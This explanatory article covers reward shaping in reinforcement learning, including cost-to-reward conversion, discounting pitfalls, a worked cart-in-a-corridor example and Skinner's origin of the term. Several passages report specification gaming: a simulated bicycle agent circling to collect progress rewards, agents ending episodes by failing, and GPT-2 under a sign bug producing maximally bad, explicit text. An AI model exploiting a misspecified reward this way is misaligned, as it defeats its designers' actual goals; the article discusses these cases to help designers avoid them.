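# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning: turning a cost function into a reward and adding terms that help learning

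## Costs, rewards and what is meant by shaping

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to make a sequence of decisions by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. Reward shaping adds further rewards to the reward that defines the task, usually to give the program useful feedback earlier in training. These additions can speed up learning, but they can also change what the program ends up doing, and much of the theory concerns when this happens.

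### The terms of reinforcement learning

The agent is the learning program, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step the environment is in some state s, which describes the situation fully enough that knowing the earlier history would not improve a forecast of what comes next. The agent picks an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r, which is a single number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent's task is to find a good one.

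The yardstick for a policy is the return, the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly a reward loses weight with delay. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting. First, with γ below 1, the return (the discounted sum of rewards) stays finite even if the run never ends, provided the rewards are bounded. Second, discounting favours policies that reach their goal quickly. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it arrives after 15 steps, but 0.84 if it arrives after 17.

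Many tasks have a natural end. A run of such a task from start to finish is called an episode. A state that ends the episode is called a terminal state, and the agent receives no further reward after it.

Chance often plays a part in what happens, so theory deals in expected returns. The value function V(s) of a policy gives the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows that policy from there. A close relative, Q(s, a), gives the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and only then follows the policy. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. Values in neighbouring states hang together, because the return from now on equals the next reward plus γ times the return from the next state:

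V(s) = expected value of [r + γV(s′)]

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could, in a small problem, compute the optimal policy from equations of this kind. Usually it lacks that knowledge and has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning, one of the standard methods, corrects the estimate for a state after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

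Here η is a small step size, and the bracket is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. With this rule, learning is slow when rewards come late. Suppose that all estimates start at 0 and that the only reward comes at the end of a hundred steps through a hundred different states. The first successful run changes only the estimate for the last state before the reward. Each further run along the same path carries the information back one more state. More elaborate methods spread it faster, but the agent still has to work out which of many decisions earned the reward. This is the temporal credit assignment problem, which Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, considers perhaps the biggest challenge in reinforcement learning.

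### From a cost to a training reward

People who design controllers or optimise schedules are more used to minimising something, such as fuel burned, hours of delay or distance from a target. They define a cost function, c for a single step and J for a whole run, and look for the behaviour that minimises J. Murphy notes that control theory calls the environment the plant and the agent the controller, and uses costs instead of rewards.

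The problems are much the same despite the different vocabulary. Sutton, Barto and Williams, in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, divide control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the controller must follow a reference trajectory, as when cruise control holds a car at a set speed. In optimal control, it must maximise or minimise some measure of the system's behaviour, and it doesn't need a reference trajectory. They class reinforcement learning as an optimal control method that adapts from experience.

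An engineer who has a cost and wants to use reinforcement learning therefore has a simple recipe to hand:

**training reward = −cost + auxiliary terms**

The task reward is the cost with its sign reversed, r = −c, which puts the original objective in the form the learning algorithm needs. An auxiliary term is anything the designer adds to the task reward, for any purpose.

Some projects use only the task reward. Robohub's *Dexterous manipulation with reinforcement learning* describes a robot hand that has to turn a valve, with a reward equal to the negative distance between the valve's current orientation and the desired one. This reward is simply the negative of a cost. The article calls it a weak signal for finding a complex, coordinated movement, and says that doing so typically takes many trials. Each trial on a physical robot takes time and wears out parts, so there is a strong temptation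 to add a more informative term.

The agent trains on the sum of the task reward and any added terms, but the designer judges the trained policy by the cost J alone. An agent can therefore do very well on the training reward and badly on the cost. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) bases its theory on the same distinction, with R + F used for training and R for evaluation, where R is the task reward and F is the added term. Any added term raises two separate questions: whether the best policy under R + F is also the best under R, and whether the agent finds it any sooner. Bahrpeyma reports established results on the first question for specified kinds of term. Theory about speed is more limited and tied to particular constructions.

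### A cart in a corridor

An example small enough to work by hand makes these effects easier to follow. A cart stands in a corridor of six cells.

| Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ledge, ends the run | | start | | | dock, ends the run |

The cart starts in cell 2. At each step it moves one cell left or right, and every move succeeds. Cell 5 is the dock, where the designer wants the cart to go. Cell 0 is a ledge from which it falls. Both are terminal states, so the cart chooses a direction only in cells 1 to 4. A policy assigns left or right to each of these four cells, so there are sixteen possible policies.

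Each move uses 1 unit of energy, including the move that ends the run, so c = 1 at every step. The discount factor is γ = 0.9, so the rewards for successive moves are weighted 1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on. The dock is three moves from the start, and the ledge is two.

This cost measures only energy. It has no term for the dock or the ledge, although the designer cares which of them the cart reaches.

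### Three reasons to add a term

One reason to add a term is that the cost leaves out part of what the designer wants, as the cart's cost does. A penalty for falling off the ledge, or a bonus for reaching the dock, supplies the missing part. Adding the term may well change the best behaviour, and it should, because the old cost described the wrong task. Strictly speaking, such a term belongs in J. A designer who adds it only to the training reward will judge the policy by a measure already known to be incomplete.

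Other terms stand in for a constraint, such as a minimum battery charge or a limit on how hard a robot arm may press. Such constraints have no natural conversion into units of energy or time, but a standard learning algorithm takes in only one reward number per step. The designer therefore subtracts a penalty for each violation and chooses a penalty weight, which sets how much a violation counts. Here too the designer is trying to change the best behaviour. The aim is to find the lowest-cost policy that satisfies the constraint, which may have a higher cost than the best policy without it. Evaluating the result therefore requires a record of violations as well as the cost.

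A shaping term, written F, is added to the reward only to make learning easier. For example, the designer might give the cart a small reward for each move towards the dock, without valuing those moves for their own sake. A well-designed shaping term helps the agent reach a good policy sooner and leaves the best policy unchanged.

Konidaris and Barto (2005), in *Autonomous Shaping*, warn that added rewards take considerable effort to design and may alter the optimal solution, causing unexpected behaviour. In the best-known case, which Bahrpeyma recounts, an agent on a simulated bicycle rode in circles to collect rewards for progress instead of going to the goal. Potential-based shaping, one family of shaping terms, provably leaves the optimal policy unchanged under stated conditions.

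A reader cannot tell the purpose of a reward term from its formula alone. For example, a robot's reward may include a small penalty on motor current. The designer may have added it to save electricity, which makes it part of the objective, or to keep the motors within a thermal limit, which makes it a rough substitute for a constraint. The designer may also have added it because the robot learns faster when it doesn't flail about early in training. The code is the same in all three cases, but someone who later wants to remove or double the penalty needs to know which case applies.

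People often call all of these terms shaping, which blurs the distinction. Wiewiora (2017), in the encyclopedia entry *Reward Shaping*, keeps fairly close to the narrow sense, in which shaping supplements an obvious natural reward, such as a win in a game or a profit in finance, with rewards for progress towards a good solution. Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, use the word for the "copious amounts of reward engineering" that most practical algorithms need. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) introduces reward shaping as a way to speed up learning, with the usual formula in which the extra reward is added to the original, and then applies it to ethical conduct, where the aim is to change behaviour. Under Bahrpeyma's definition, only a term added to the task reward counts as shaping, while a learned reward that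 replaces the task reward is something else, and the standard guarantees do not automatically carry over to it.

### Where the word comes from

The psychologist B. F. Skinner used the word "shaping" for a method of training animals. A trainer who wants a pigeon to peck at a spot on the wall could wait a very long time for the first peck. So the trainer gives food when the bird turns towards the spot, then only when it moves towards it, then only when it comes closer, and finally only when its beak touches the spot. Skinner recalled in a passage from *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (posted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2022) that in 1943 he, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman shaped a pigeon to swipe at a ball during a wartime project sponsored by the food company General Mills. The result so impressed Breland that he left academic psychology to train animals commercially.

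Robot learning researchers adopted the term "shaping" in the 1990s. In 1992, Vijaykumar Gullapalli and Andrew Barto presented shaping as a way to accelerate reinforcement learning. Dorigo and Colombetti (1994), in *Robot shaping*, used reinforcement learning to teach simulated and real robots a behaviour that the designer had chosen in advance. They got their best results when both the agent's architecture and the training strategy matched the structure of that behaviour. In *Crawling Towards the Light*, a review of Dorigo and Colombetti's later book, Shalizi traces both "shaping" and "reinforcement" to Skinner. Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997), in *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, imitated the animal trainer's procedure most closely. They gave a mobile robot a set of innate behaviours and modified them gradually through well-timed reinforcement.

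Maja Mataric worked on the reward itself in *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (1996), which describes four wheeled robots that learned to forage for pucks. Each had to learn when to avoid, disperse, search, go home or rest, given four yes-or-no conditions such as whether it was holding a puck. Besides rewards for reaching goals, the robots received reinforcement from "progress estimators", functions that return a positive or negative number according to measurable progress towards a particular goal. The idea came partly from control, as Mataric regarded ordinary immediate reinforcement as a weak version of the error signal in learning control that keeps only the error's sign and not its size. *Reinforcement Learning in the Multi-Robot Domain*, on the same line of work, calls the result "shaped reinforcement".

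In reinforcement learning, the word "shaping" came to cover two techniques. Konidaris and Barto describe one as making the task gradually harder, so that the agent can build on what it learned from easier versions, and the other as adding intermediate rewards without changing the task. The second became the usual meaning. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) describe agents that learn from a person's signals of approval and disapproval. They explain in a footnote that they mean shaping in the animal trainer's sense, since most of the reinforcement learning literature reserved the term for methods that merge the shaping signal with the environment's reward.

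Skinner's trainer stops feeding the pigeon for turning its head once it has learned to do so, and from then on the bird can earn food only by getting closer to the final behaviour. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a shaping term in its classical form stays fixed throughout training, as Bahrpeyma points out, so the agent can go on collecting reward for the early steps long after it has mastered them.

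## Reversing the sign of a cost function

A designer has to turn the cost into a reward before adding any shaping term. Reversing the sign of a whole run's cost does this with no side effects. Difficulties begin when the designer divides the run's cost among its steps, and they grow when the learning algorithm discounts the step costs.

### Why −J and J select the same policies

The expected cost of a run under policy π is J(π). If the reward for each run is minus its cost, the expected reward is −J(π), because the average of the negated costs is minus the average cost. When J(π₁) is smaller than J(π₂), −J(π₁) is larger than −J(π₂), so the policy with the lowest expected cost has the highest expected reward, and the other policies also keep their ranking. Multiplying the reward by a positive number a doesn't change the ranking, since −aJ(π₁) is still larger than −aJ(π₂).

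Reversing the sign of the cost does not change how the cart's sixteen policies rank, and neither does multiplying the resulting rewards by 100. With γ = 0.9, the policies have only three different discounted costs. Four policies run the cart off the ledge in two moves, at a cost of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Two reach the dock in three moves, at a cost of 2.71. The other ten move the cart back and forth between two neighbouring cells forever, at a cost of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. As rewards, these become −1.9, −2.71 and −10, or −190, −271 and −1,000 after multiplying by 100. Running off the ledge ranks best in every case because the energy cost leaves out the harm of falling, and reversing the sign does not add it.

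The multiplier has to apply to the entire reward. If the designer doubles the energy cost but leaves a docking bonus unchanged, their relative weight changes, and the best policy may change too. *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) plants a bug of this kind in one of its test programs, a grid world with large and small treasures. The bug cuts the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5, which gives an agent good reason to stay near the small ones. Another planted bug is reward clipping, a widely used technique that replaces any reward beyond a fixed limit with the limit itself. Here it makes the large and small treasures worth the same.

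The scale of the reward can also affect learning even when it doesn't change the best policy. A neural network that learns with a fixed step size makes bigger adjustments when the rewards are bigger. Many programs therefore normalise rewards, but *muPRL* (2024), a testing method based on faults from real reinforcement learning code, lists unnecessary normalisation as a fault that harms training. *Towards a Reinforcement Learning Environment Toolbox for Intelligent Electric Motor Control* (2019) offers a second version of its error-based rewards, raised by 1 so that perfect control earns 1 instead of 0, because some agents learn differently from positive and negative rewards. Adding a constant to the reward at every step is riskier than scaling it, since the constant can change the best policy when runs differ in length.

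### Paying at the end, at each step or by improvement

Suppose an agent edits a delivery schedule three times, and J_t is the cost of the schedule after t edits. The designer cares only about the final schedule. The most literal reward is −J₃ after the last edit and zero before it. This reward matches the objective exactly, but the agent gets no feedback on its first two edits.

The designer can instead pay for each improvement as it happens, with the reward J_t − J_{t+1}. If there is no discounting, the intermediate costs cancel:

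(J₀ − J₁) + (J₁ − J₂) + (J₂ − J₃) = J₀ − J₃

This cancelling is called telescoping. The agent cannot change J₀, the cost of the starting schedule, so it gets the highest total by making J₃ as low as possible. It also learns after each edit whether that edit helped.

A reward of −c at every step suits a cost that accumulates, such as fuel, because J is then the sum of the step costs and the undiscounted sum of the rewards is −J. The schedule's cost doesn't accumulate. A reward of −J_t after every edit would also encourage the agent to keep the cost of intermediate schedules low, which is the wrong objective because nobody will use the schedule until the last edit. This type of reward may suit the robot hand that turns a valve, where it favors turning the valve early as well as finishing in the right position.

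Two runs show how much the choice matters. In run A, the schedule's cost goes from 10 to 6, up to 8 and then down to 3. In run B, it drops immediately from 10 to 3.5 and stays there, so run A ends with the better schedule.

| Reward | A, no discounting | B, no discounting | A, γ = 0.9 | B, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final cost, −J₃, at the end | −3 | −3.5 | −2.43 | −2.84 |
| Improvement, J_t − J_{t+1} | 7 | 6.5 | 6.25 | 6.5 |
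| Current cost, −J_t, after every edit | −17 | −10.5 | −15.63 | −9.49 |

Improvement rewards give the right order without discounting and the wrong one with it. For run A they are 4, −2 and 5, which discounting turns into 4 − 1.8 + 4.05 = 6.25. Run B earns its whole 6.5 on the first edit, at full weight. Written out for a run of T steps, the discounted sum is

J₀ − γ^(T−1) J_T − (1 − γ)(J₁ + γJ₂ + … + γ^(T−2) J_{T−1})

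The last bracket contains the intermediate costs that no longer cancel. At γ = 0.9, each one reduces the agent's return by a tenth of its value, with later ones counting for less, so the agent has a reason to avoid passing through a high-cost schedule on the way to a low-cost one.

Nasrin (2026), in *Stochastic Dynamics on Persistence Diagram Space via Reinforcement Learning*, considers an agent that edits persistence diagrams (summaries of a data set's shape) and states that its improvements add up to the overall gain in an undiscounted run of finite length, but not in a discounted one. Nasrin's simplest remedy is to go back to the terminal reward. To keep feedback along the way, a designer can add J_t − γJ_{t+1}, where J_t is the cost at step t. This is a case of potential-based shaping, and its discounted sum telescopes.

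The terminal reward is safe here because both runs have three steps. If the agent can choose how long to keep editing, it may favor a worse schedule that arrives later, because discounting reduces a final cost of 3 on the third step to 2.43 and a final cost of 3.5 on the tenth step to 1.36.

### Discounting rewards delay

The same thing happens whenever an agent can postpone a cost. At γ = 0.9, a cost of 12 incurred three steps from now is weighted by 0.729 to give 8.75, so the agent prefers it to a cost of 10 now. Reversing the sign does not cause this, because an agent that minimised discounted cost would make the same choice. Whether the choice is a mistake depends on what the designer means by J. For money that earns interest, some preference for paying later makes sense. For fuel or hours of delay, most people would judge the run by its undiscounted total, and by that measure the agent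 has wasted 2 units.

Raising the discount factor γ above about 0.941 solves this problem, because 12γ³ then exceeds 10 and the agent incurs the cost of 10 immediately. *Reward Tweaking* (2020) defines the critical discount factor as the lowest γ at which the best policy for the discounted reward is also best for the undiscounted total. It is 1/3 in an example from the paper and about 0.941 for the choice between 10 and 12, but in a large problem the designer seldom knows the critical value. The paper's method keeps γ low and looks for a substitute reward whose discounted sum leads the agent to maximise the original total.

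Simply setting γ very close to 1 has drawbacks. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it destabilises training and slows convergence. They also argue that it can fail altogether when an agent can go round in circles. In their example, the agent pays 1 to move from a first state to a second. From there it can pay 1 more to finish, or return to the first state and receive a reward of γ. Each trip round the loop loses 1 − γ, so the plain total of an agent that never leaves sinks without limit, whereas finishing costs 2 altogether. In the discounted return, however, each payment of 1 after the first cancels against the reward just before it:

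−1 + γ² − γ² + γ⁴ − γ⁴ + … = −1

Finishing has a discounted return of −1 − γ, which is lower, so the agent stays in the loop.

This works for every γ below 1 partly because one of the rewards is itself equal to γ. With that reward fixed at 0.9, a discount factor of 0.97 is high enough to make the agent finish. The example therefore shows that no single γ is safe for every problem, but not that some fixed problem goes wrong for every γ. Yin and colleagues derive a bound that is more useful to a designer. One part of the possible loss grows with (1 − γ) times the length of the longest run, and further training doesn't reduce it, so longer runs need a γ closer to 1.

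Giving different discount factors to different parts of an objective can make an agent put off work for ever. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) describes an agent that can work or play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Working for ever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The best plan is to play once and then work for ever, which is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2. So the agent plays, planning to work from the next step on. At the next step it faces the same choice and plays again. It ends up playing for ever, which is worth only 1. To follow the best plan, the agent would have to remember that it has already played.

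### Curved functions of the cost

Some designers replace −J with exp(−J) or 1/J, perhaps because they want a reward that is positive or stays between 0 and 1. Both functions fall as J rises, so they rank outcomes in the same order as −J when the outcomes are certain. They can rank gambles differently, because the agent maximises its average reward and a nonlinear function of J changes how much each outcome contributes to that average.

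With −J as the reward, a certain cost of 2 is better than an even chance of 0 or 5, because its expected reward is −2 rather than −2.5. With exp(−J), the gamble is better. Its expected reward is 0.503, almost all of it from the zero-cost outcome, while the certain cost gives 0.135. The curve is nearly flat at high costs, so the size of a high cost has little effect on the agent's choice. Raising the 5 to 50 lowers the gamble's expected reward only from 0.503 to 0.500. With 1/J, a certain cost of 2 gives 0.5, while an even chance of 1 or 4 gives 0.625 despite its higher average cost. Squaring the cost has the opposite effect. With −J², the agent prefers a certain cost of 3 to an even chance of 0 or 5, although the gamble has a lower average cost.

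A designer may well want a cautious agent, but the attitude to risk should then be a deliberate part of the objective, not a side effect of a formula chosen for its convenient range.

A curve can also change the order of outcomes if it is applied to each step before the results are added up. Step costs of 3 and 0 total 3, less than the 3.2 from two steps at 1.6. After squaring, the totals are 9 and 5.12, so the order reverses. This matters in control engineering, where the usual cost is the sum of squared errors. Engel and Babuška (2014), in *On-line Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Motion Control*, observe that squares are justified mainly because they allow an exact solution for linear systems. Reinforcement learning finds its solutions numerically, so this justification doesn't apply.

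Engel and Babuška compared rewards on a one-joint robot arm that had to rise from hanging straight down to horizontal and stay there. Their quadratic reward penalised the squared angle error and the squared velocity. It did not penalise motor voltage, including the voltage needed to hold the arm up. The arm quickly got close to the target but stopped short of it. Over 50 experiments of 200 trials each, the average remaining error was 0.1416 radians, about 8 degrees. With absolute values in place of squares, it was 0.0452 radians, under 3 degrees.

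They trace the difference to the start of the movement. Under the quadratic reward, roughly the first ten of the hundred steps, when the arm is far from the target, account for more than 90% of the accumulated penalty. Under the absolute-value reward, they account for about 60%. Discounting makes this worse. Without discounting, the accumulated penalty for a small permanent error would eventually exceed the penalty for moving fast, but in their discounted example it never does.

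The reward based on square roots did worst in the experiments, with an average error of 0.2492 radians. By this reasoning it should have outperformed the others, since it puts only about 40% of the penalty at the start. Instead, learning became unstable, and Engel and Babuška could not explain why. The quadratic reward gave slightly faster and steadier learning than the absolute-value one. The shape of a cost function evidently affects how well the agent learns as well as what it is trying to achieve.

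*Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (Wang, Zheng and Lin, 2024) reports the same pattern in two simulated driving tasks. In cruise control, the gap to the car in front ended 0.27 metres off target with a quadratic reward and 0.0029 metres off with an absolute-value reward. In a lane change, the errors were 0.023 and 0.000055 metres. But the absolute-value reward gave a rougher ride, with sharp peaks in the rate of change of acceleration.

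Wang and colleagues' figures suggest a different cause from the one on the robot arm. A numerical optimiser working on the same quadratic cost brought the cruise-control error below a millionth of a metre, so the learned controller's error of 0.27 metres was not optimal under that cost. Even so, the learned controller's total cost was 9.24, close to the optimiser's 9.12. With their weights, an error of 0.27 metres adds about 0.0001 to the quadratic cost of a step, compared with about 0.006 to the absolute-value cost, so the quadratic reward gives the agent very little to learn from near the target.

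Their remedy keeps the squared terms and adds a penalty on accumulated error. The penalty either counts only errors after the car has had time to settle or gives later errors more weight. The first version cut the cruise-control error to 0.0073 metres and avoided the peaks. But the agent's only inputs are the spacing error, the speed difference and the acceleration, so it cannot observe the accumulated error that now determines part of its reward.

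### Objectives that are not sums

Some costs inherently depend on the history of the run. An electricity customer may pay for the highest load of the month, regardless of the load in other hours. An engineer searching for a good design cares about the best one found, even if the search later moves to worse ones. Standard algorithms maximise a sum of step rewards, but neither of these quantities is a sum of step costs.

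The fix is to add the missing history to the state and penalize changes in it. For a peak load, this means adding the highest load so far, which starts at 0. The reward at each step is minus the amount by which the new load exceeds that number, or 0 if it does not. With loads of 4, 7, 5 and 9, the rewards are −4, −3, 0 and −2, which add up to −9, or minus the peak. The agent needs to see the highest load so far because a load of 8 gives a reward of 0 if that number is 9, but −4 if it is 4.

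In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024) generalize this approach. They reward each step by the change in the objective and add to the state the summary of past rewards needed to calculate it. This summary is one number for a maximum or minimum and three for the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's average return divided by its standard deviation. Nägele and colleagues prove that the new rewards have the same expected sum as the original objective under any policy, so ordinary algorithms and their guarantees apply. They do not discount rewards. With a γ below 1, early changes in the peak count for more than late ones, for the same reason that improvement rewards fail to telescope.

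A two-step problem shows why an agent may need to remember earlier rewards. The objective is the smaller of two rewards. The first is 1 or −1 with equal probability. For the second, the agent chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a first reward of 1, the gamble is better because the minimum averages 0.7, compared with 0 for the certain option. After a first reward of −1, the certain 0 is better because the minimum can't rise above −1 and the gamble could lower it to −2. An agent that remembers the first reward and chooses accordingly averages −0.15, while one that always gambles averages −0.2. An earlier method, which changes the learning rule but not the state, always takes the certain 0 and averages −0.5.

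Drug discovery has the same structure as the engineer's search, since only the best molecule found in a run matters. In *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020) derived a new form of the value equation for this problem and proved that learning converges. According to Nägele and colleagues, Cui and Yu later showed that this approach guarantees the best policy only when the environment involves no chance.

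When the goal is to find the best design at any point in a run, Nägele and colleagues reward the agent only when it sets a new record, by the amount of the improvement. If successive designs have costs of 10, 6, 8 and 3, the rewards are 4, 0 and 3. The agent loses nothing by going through the worse design at 8, and it doesn't have to learn when to stop. The researchers tested this on simplifying diagrams that represent quantum processes, where the cost is the number of nodes and the agent has 20 steps. An agent with ordinary improvement rewards needed about twice as many training steps to reach the best performance. In a search for quantum error-correcting codes, record-only rewards made practically no difference. In a related task, preparing quantum states for such codes, they raised average performance during training by 3% to 62%. On runs of many hundreds of steps, learning started slowly,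 possibly because an untrained agent mostly makes the design worse and gets no reward.

The other experiments were mixed as well. A simulated lunar lander penalised for its top speed found consistently better compromises between speed and its other goals than one penalised for squared speed at every step. Investment agents that maximised the exact Sharpe ratio reached 13.33 in the years they trained on, while those that used a standard approximation reached 10.51, but in later test years the two were nearly level, at 0.51 and 0.53.

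The same device can build in a chosen attitude to risk. *AETDICE* (2026) applies it to a curved function of the total reward, adding the running total to the state and making each step's reward the change in the function. If the function is a straight line, the running total cancels out, so an agent that maximises plain −J does not need to track the cost it has already accumulated. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) follows a 2011 construction by Bäuerle and Ott that tracks accumulated reward to optimise the average over the worst outcomes. *R2L* (2025) uses the running total to maximise the probability that the return exceeds a chosen threshold.

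These policies still need their extra number after training, so the rewards used to compute it must remain available. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out this requirement and discusses using a learned model of the rewards in place of the real ones. A customer's meter can supply the peak load, but rewards are harder to obtain when they came from something that exists only in the laboratory, such as a simulator or a panel of human raters.

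### A sign error at OpenAI

Reversing a sign is also an easy thing to get wrong. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a case from their work on GPT-2, an early language model. One of their tasks was to train it to continue passages of fiction in a positive and happy way. Human labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a second model learned from their choices to give a continuation y of a text x a score r. The training reward was

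R = r − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to the continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model assigns to it, and β is a penalty weight. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has drifted from the original, so the second term is called a KL penalty. The penalty kept the text natural. When Ziegler and colleagues left it out of a similar experiment, the model produced strings such as "easily easily easily".

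During a reorganisation of the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, this would usually have produced incoherent text. With the sign of all of R reversed, the model earns −r + β log(π/ρ), which pays it for moving away from natural language. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The paper does not print the faulty code, but the result fits a penalty that changed sign twice and so ended up as it began:

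−r − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

Training now pushed the model towards the continuations that the labellers would like least, while keeping its English fluent. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019) describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". Because the labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage.

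The same mistake in the cart's program would be obvious on the first test. At +1 per move, the three kinds of policy earn 1.9, 2.71 and 10, so the cart shuttles between two cells for ever. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* is a forum discussion of whether such an error could be disastrous in a much stronger system. One participant wrote that training from scratch on a reversed objective usually produces a system that learns nothing, as had happened to them many times. Another was still worried because the error had already occurred once at a major AI company. The first participant's experience is informal evidence, but it fits the GPT-2 case, in which the model could already write before the faulty training began and the KL penalty preserved that ability.

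The researchers at OpenAI were asleep, so nobody there noticed the error until training had finished. The labellers were still working, and Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving them an equivalent of Toyota's Andon cord so that any labeller could stop a training run that had gone wrong.

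## Negative rewards and the end of an episode

Reversing the sign of a cost such as energy gives a reward that is negative at every step. Reaching a terminal state stops these losses, so an agent can get a higher total reward by ending the episode early, even by failing.

### Why the cart drives off the ledge

When the reward is the negative of the energy cost, the cart does best by driving off the ledge, which returns −1.9, compared with −2.71 for docking and −10 for wandering forever. Energy per trip is a good way to compare routes only when they all reach the dock.

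One repair is to charge the cart an extra K for falling, on the move that takes it over the edge. From the start, this is the second move, so the charge has a weight of 0.9 and falling costs 1.9 + 0.9K in total. Docking is better if

1.9 + 0.9K > 2.71, or K > 0.9

A bonus of more than 1 for docking would also work. But these thresholds hold only for a cart in cell 2. From cell 1, the total penalty is 1 + K for falling and 3.439 for docking, which takes four moves, so K must exceed 2.439. With K = 2, the cart docks from its usual start but drives off the ledge if something knocks it into cell 1.

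A charge K above 9 is enough in a corridor of any length. A cart that keeps moving forever loses 10 in total, and one that falls from cell 1 loses 1 + K, so falling is worse whenever K is above 9. For a step cost c, the threshold is γc/(1 − γ), which at γ = 0.99 is 99 times the step cost. From here on, the charge for falling is 10. Falling from the start then returns −10.9, and docking is the best policy from every cell. The charge belongs in J too, as does any missing part of the objective.

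The charge can't replace the rest of the objective. If the designer kept the charge but dropped the energy cost, docking and wandering would both return 0, and the cart would have no reason to dock. *RLVP* (2026), which trains agents with verifiable penalties for bad steps, calls this the inaction trap. When training used a penalty but no reward for the outcome, success fell to zero on every random seed. The paper also advises against penalising steps just for making no progress, because the easiest way to avoid that penalty is to take no steps.

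### Adding a constant to every step

A designer who wants to avoid negative rewards might add 2 to the reward for every step. Each move then earns +1, as it did with the sign error, and the cart never docks because wandering gives a return of 10 and docking gives only 2.71. The penalty for falling doesn't change this, because a wandering cart doesn't fall.

In a run of T steps, adding a constant k to every reward raises the return by

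k(1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = k(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

If every run has the same length, this amount is the same for every policy, so their ranking doesn't change. The same is true if every run goes on forever, because the amount is then always k/(1 − γ). The ranking can change when the length of a run depends on the policy. For the cart, a constant of 2 adds 3.8 to a two-move run off the ledge, 5.42 to a three-move run to the dock and 20 to endless wandering.

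*Gymnasium* (2024), the paper on a widely used software interface for reinforcement learning, explains that theory usually represents the end of an episode as entry into an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. Adding 2 to the reward for each move but nothing to the steps in the absorbing state favours runs that stay out of it. To treat all runs equally, the designer would also have to add 2 to each step in the absorbing state, which is equivalent to adding 2 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 18 to the reward for the cart's last move. Docking would then return 17.29 and wandering 10, each 20 more than under the original reward.

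Without that lump sum, a cart that earns +1 per move needs a docking bonus of more than 9 for docking to earn more than wandering. Real reward functions often involve a similar trade-off. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a car-like robot to get out of tight spaces, with rewards of 500 for reaching the goal, −100 for a collision and −500 for a crash. Smaller terms reward movement and driving towards the exit. The paper sets the penalties in the hundreds so that the penalty for hitting a wall far exceeds what the robot can earn from the smaller terms. But the robot earns the movement reward on every step, including steps that get it no closer to the exit, so the 500 for the goal also has to exceed whatever it could earn by driving around.

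Rewards learned from human preferences raise the same issue, because preferences between runs don't determine where zero should be. In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) chose the sign of rewards learned from comparisons of simulated flights. For a landing task, where the end of the run generally meant success, they made all rewards negative so that the agent would not put off landing. Two other tasks had a fixed length, so the choice was arbitrary, and they used positive rewards, which they found easier to read.

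### The sign of the reward in imitation learning

Some of the clearest evidence comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's behaviour instead of a reward written by a designer. In one popular method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from the expert. Two common formulas for the agent's reward both rise with D, but −log(1 − D) is always positive and log D is always negative.

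*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) compared them in five small grid worlds. In two of these, the episode ends early only if the agent reaches the goal. In the other three, it can also end early if the agent fails, for example by opening the wrong door or touching lava. The researchers trained each agent from 1,000 expert runs, repeated the training with three random seeds and tested each policy 20 times. They also trained agents with D fixed at 0.5, so that the reward was the same at every step and carried no information about the expert.

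| Reward | Empty room | Locked door | Red door among four | Red door before blue | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Positive, constant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
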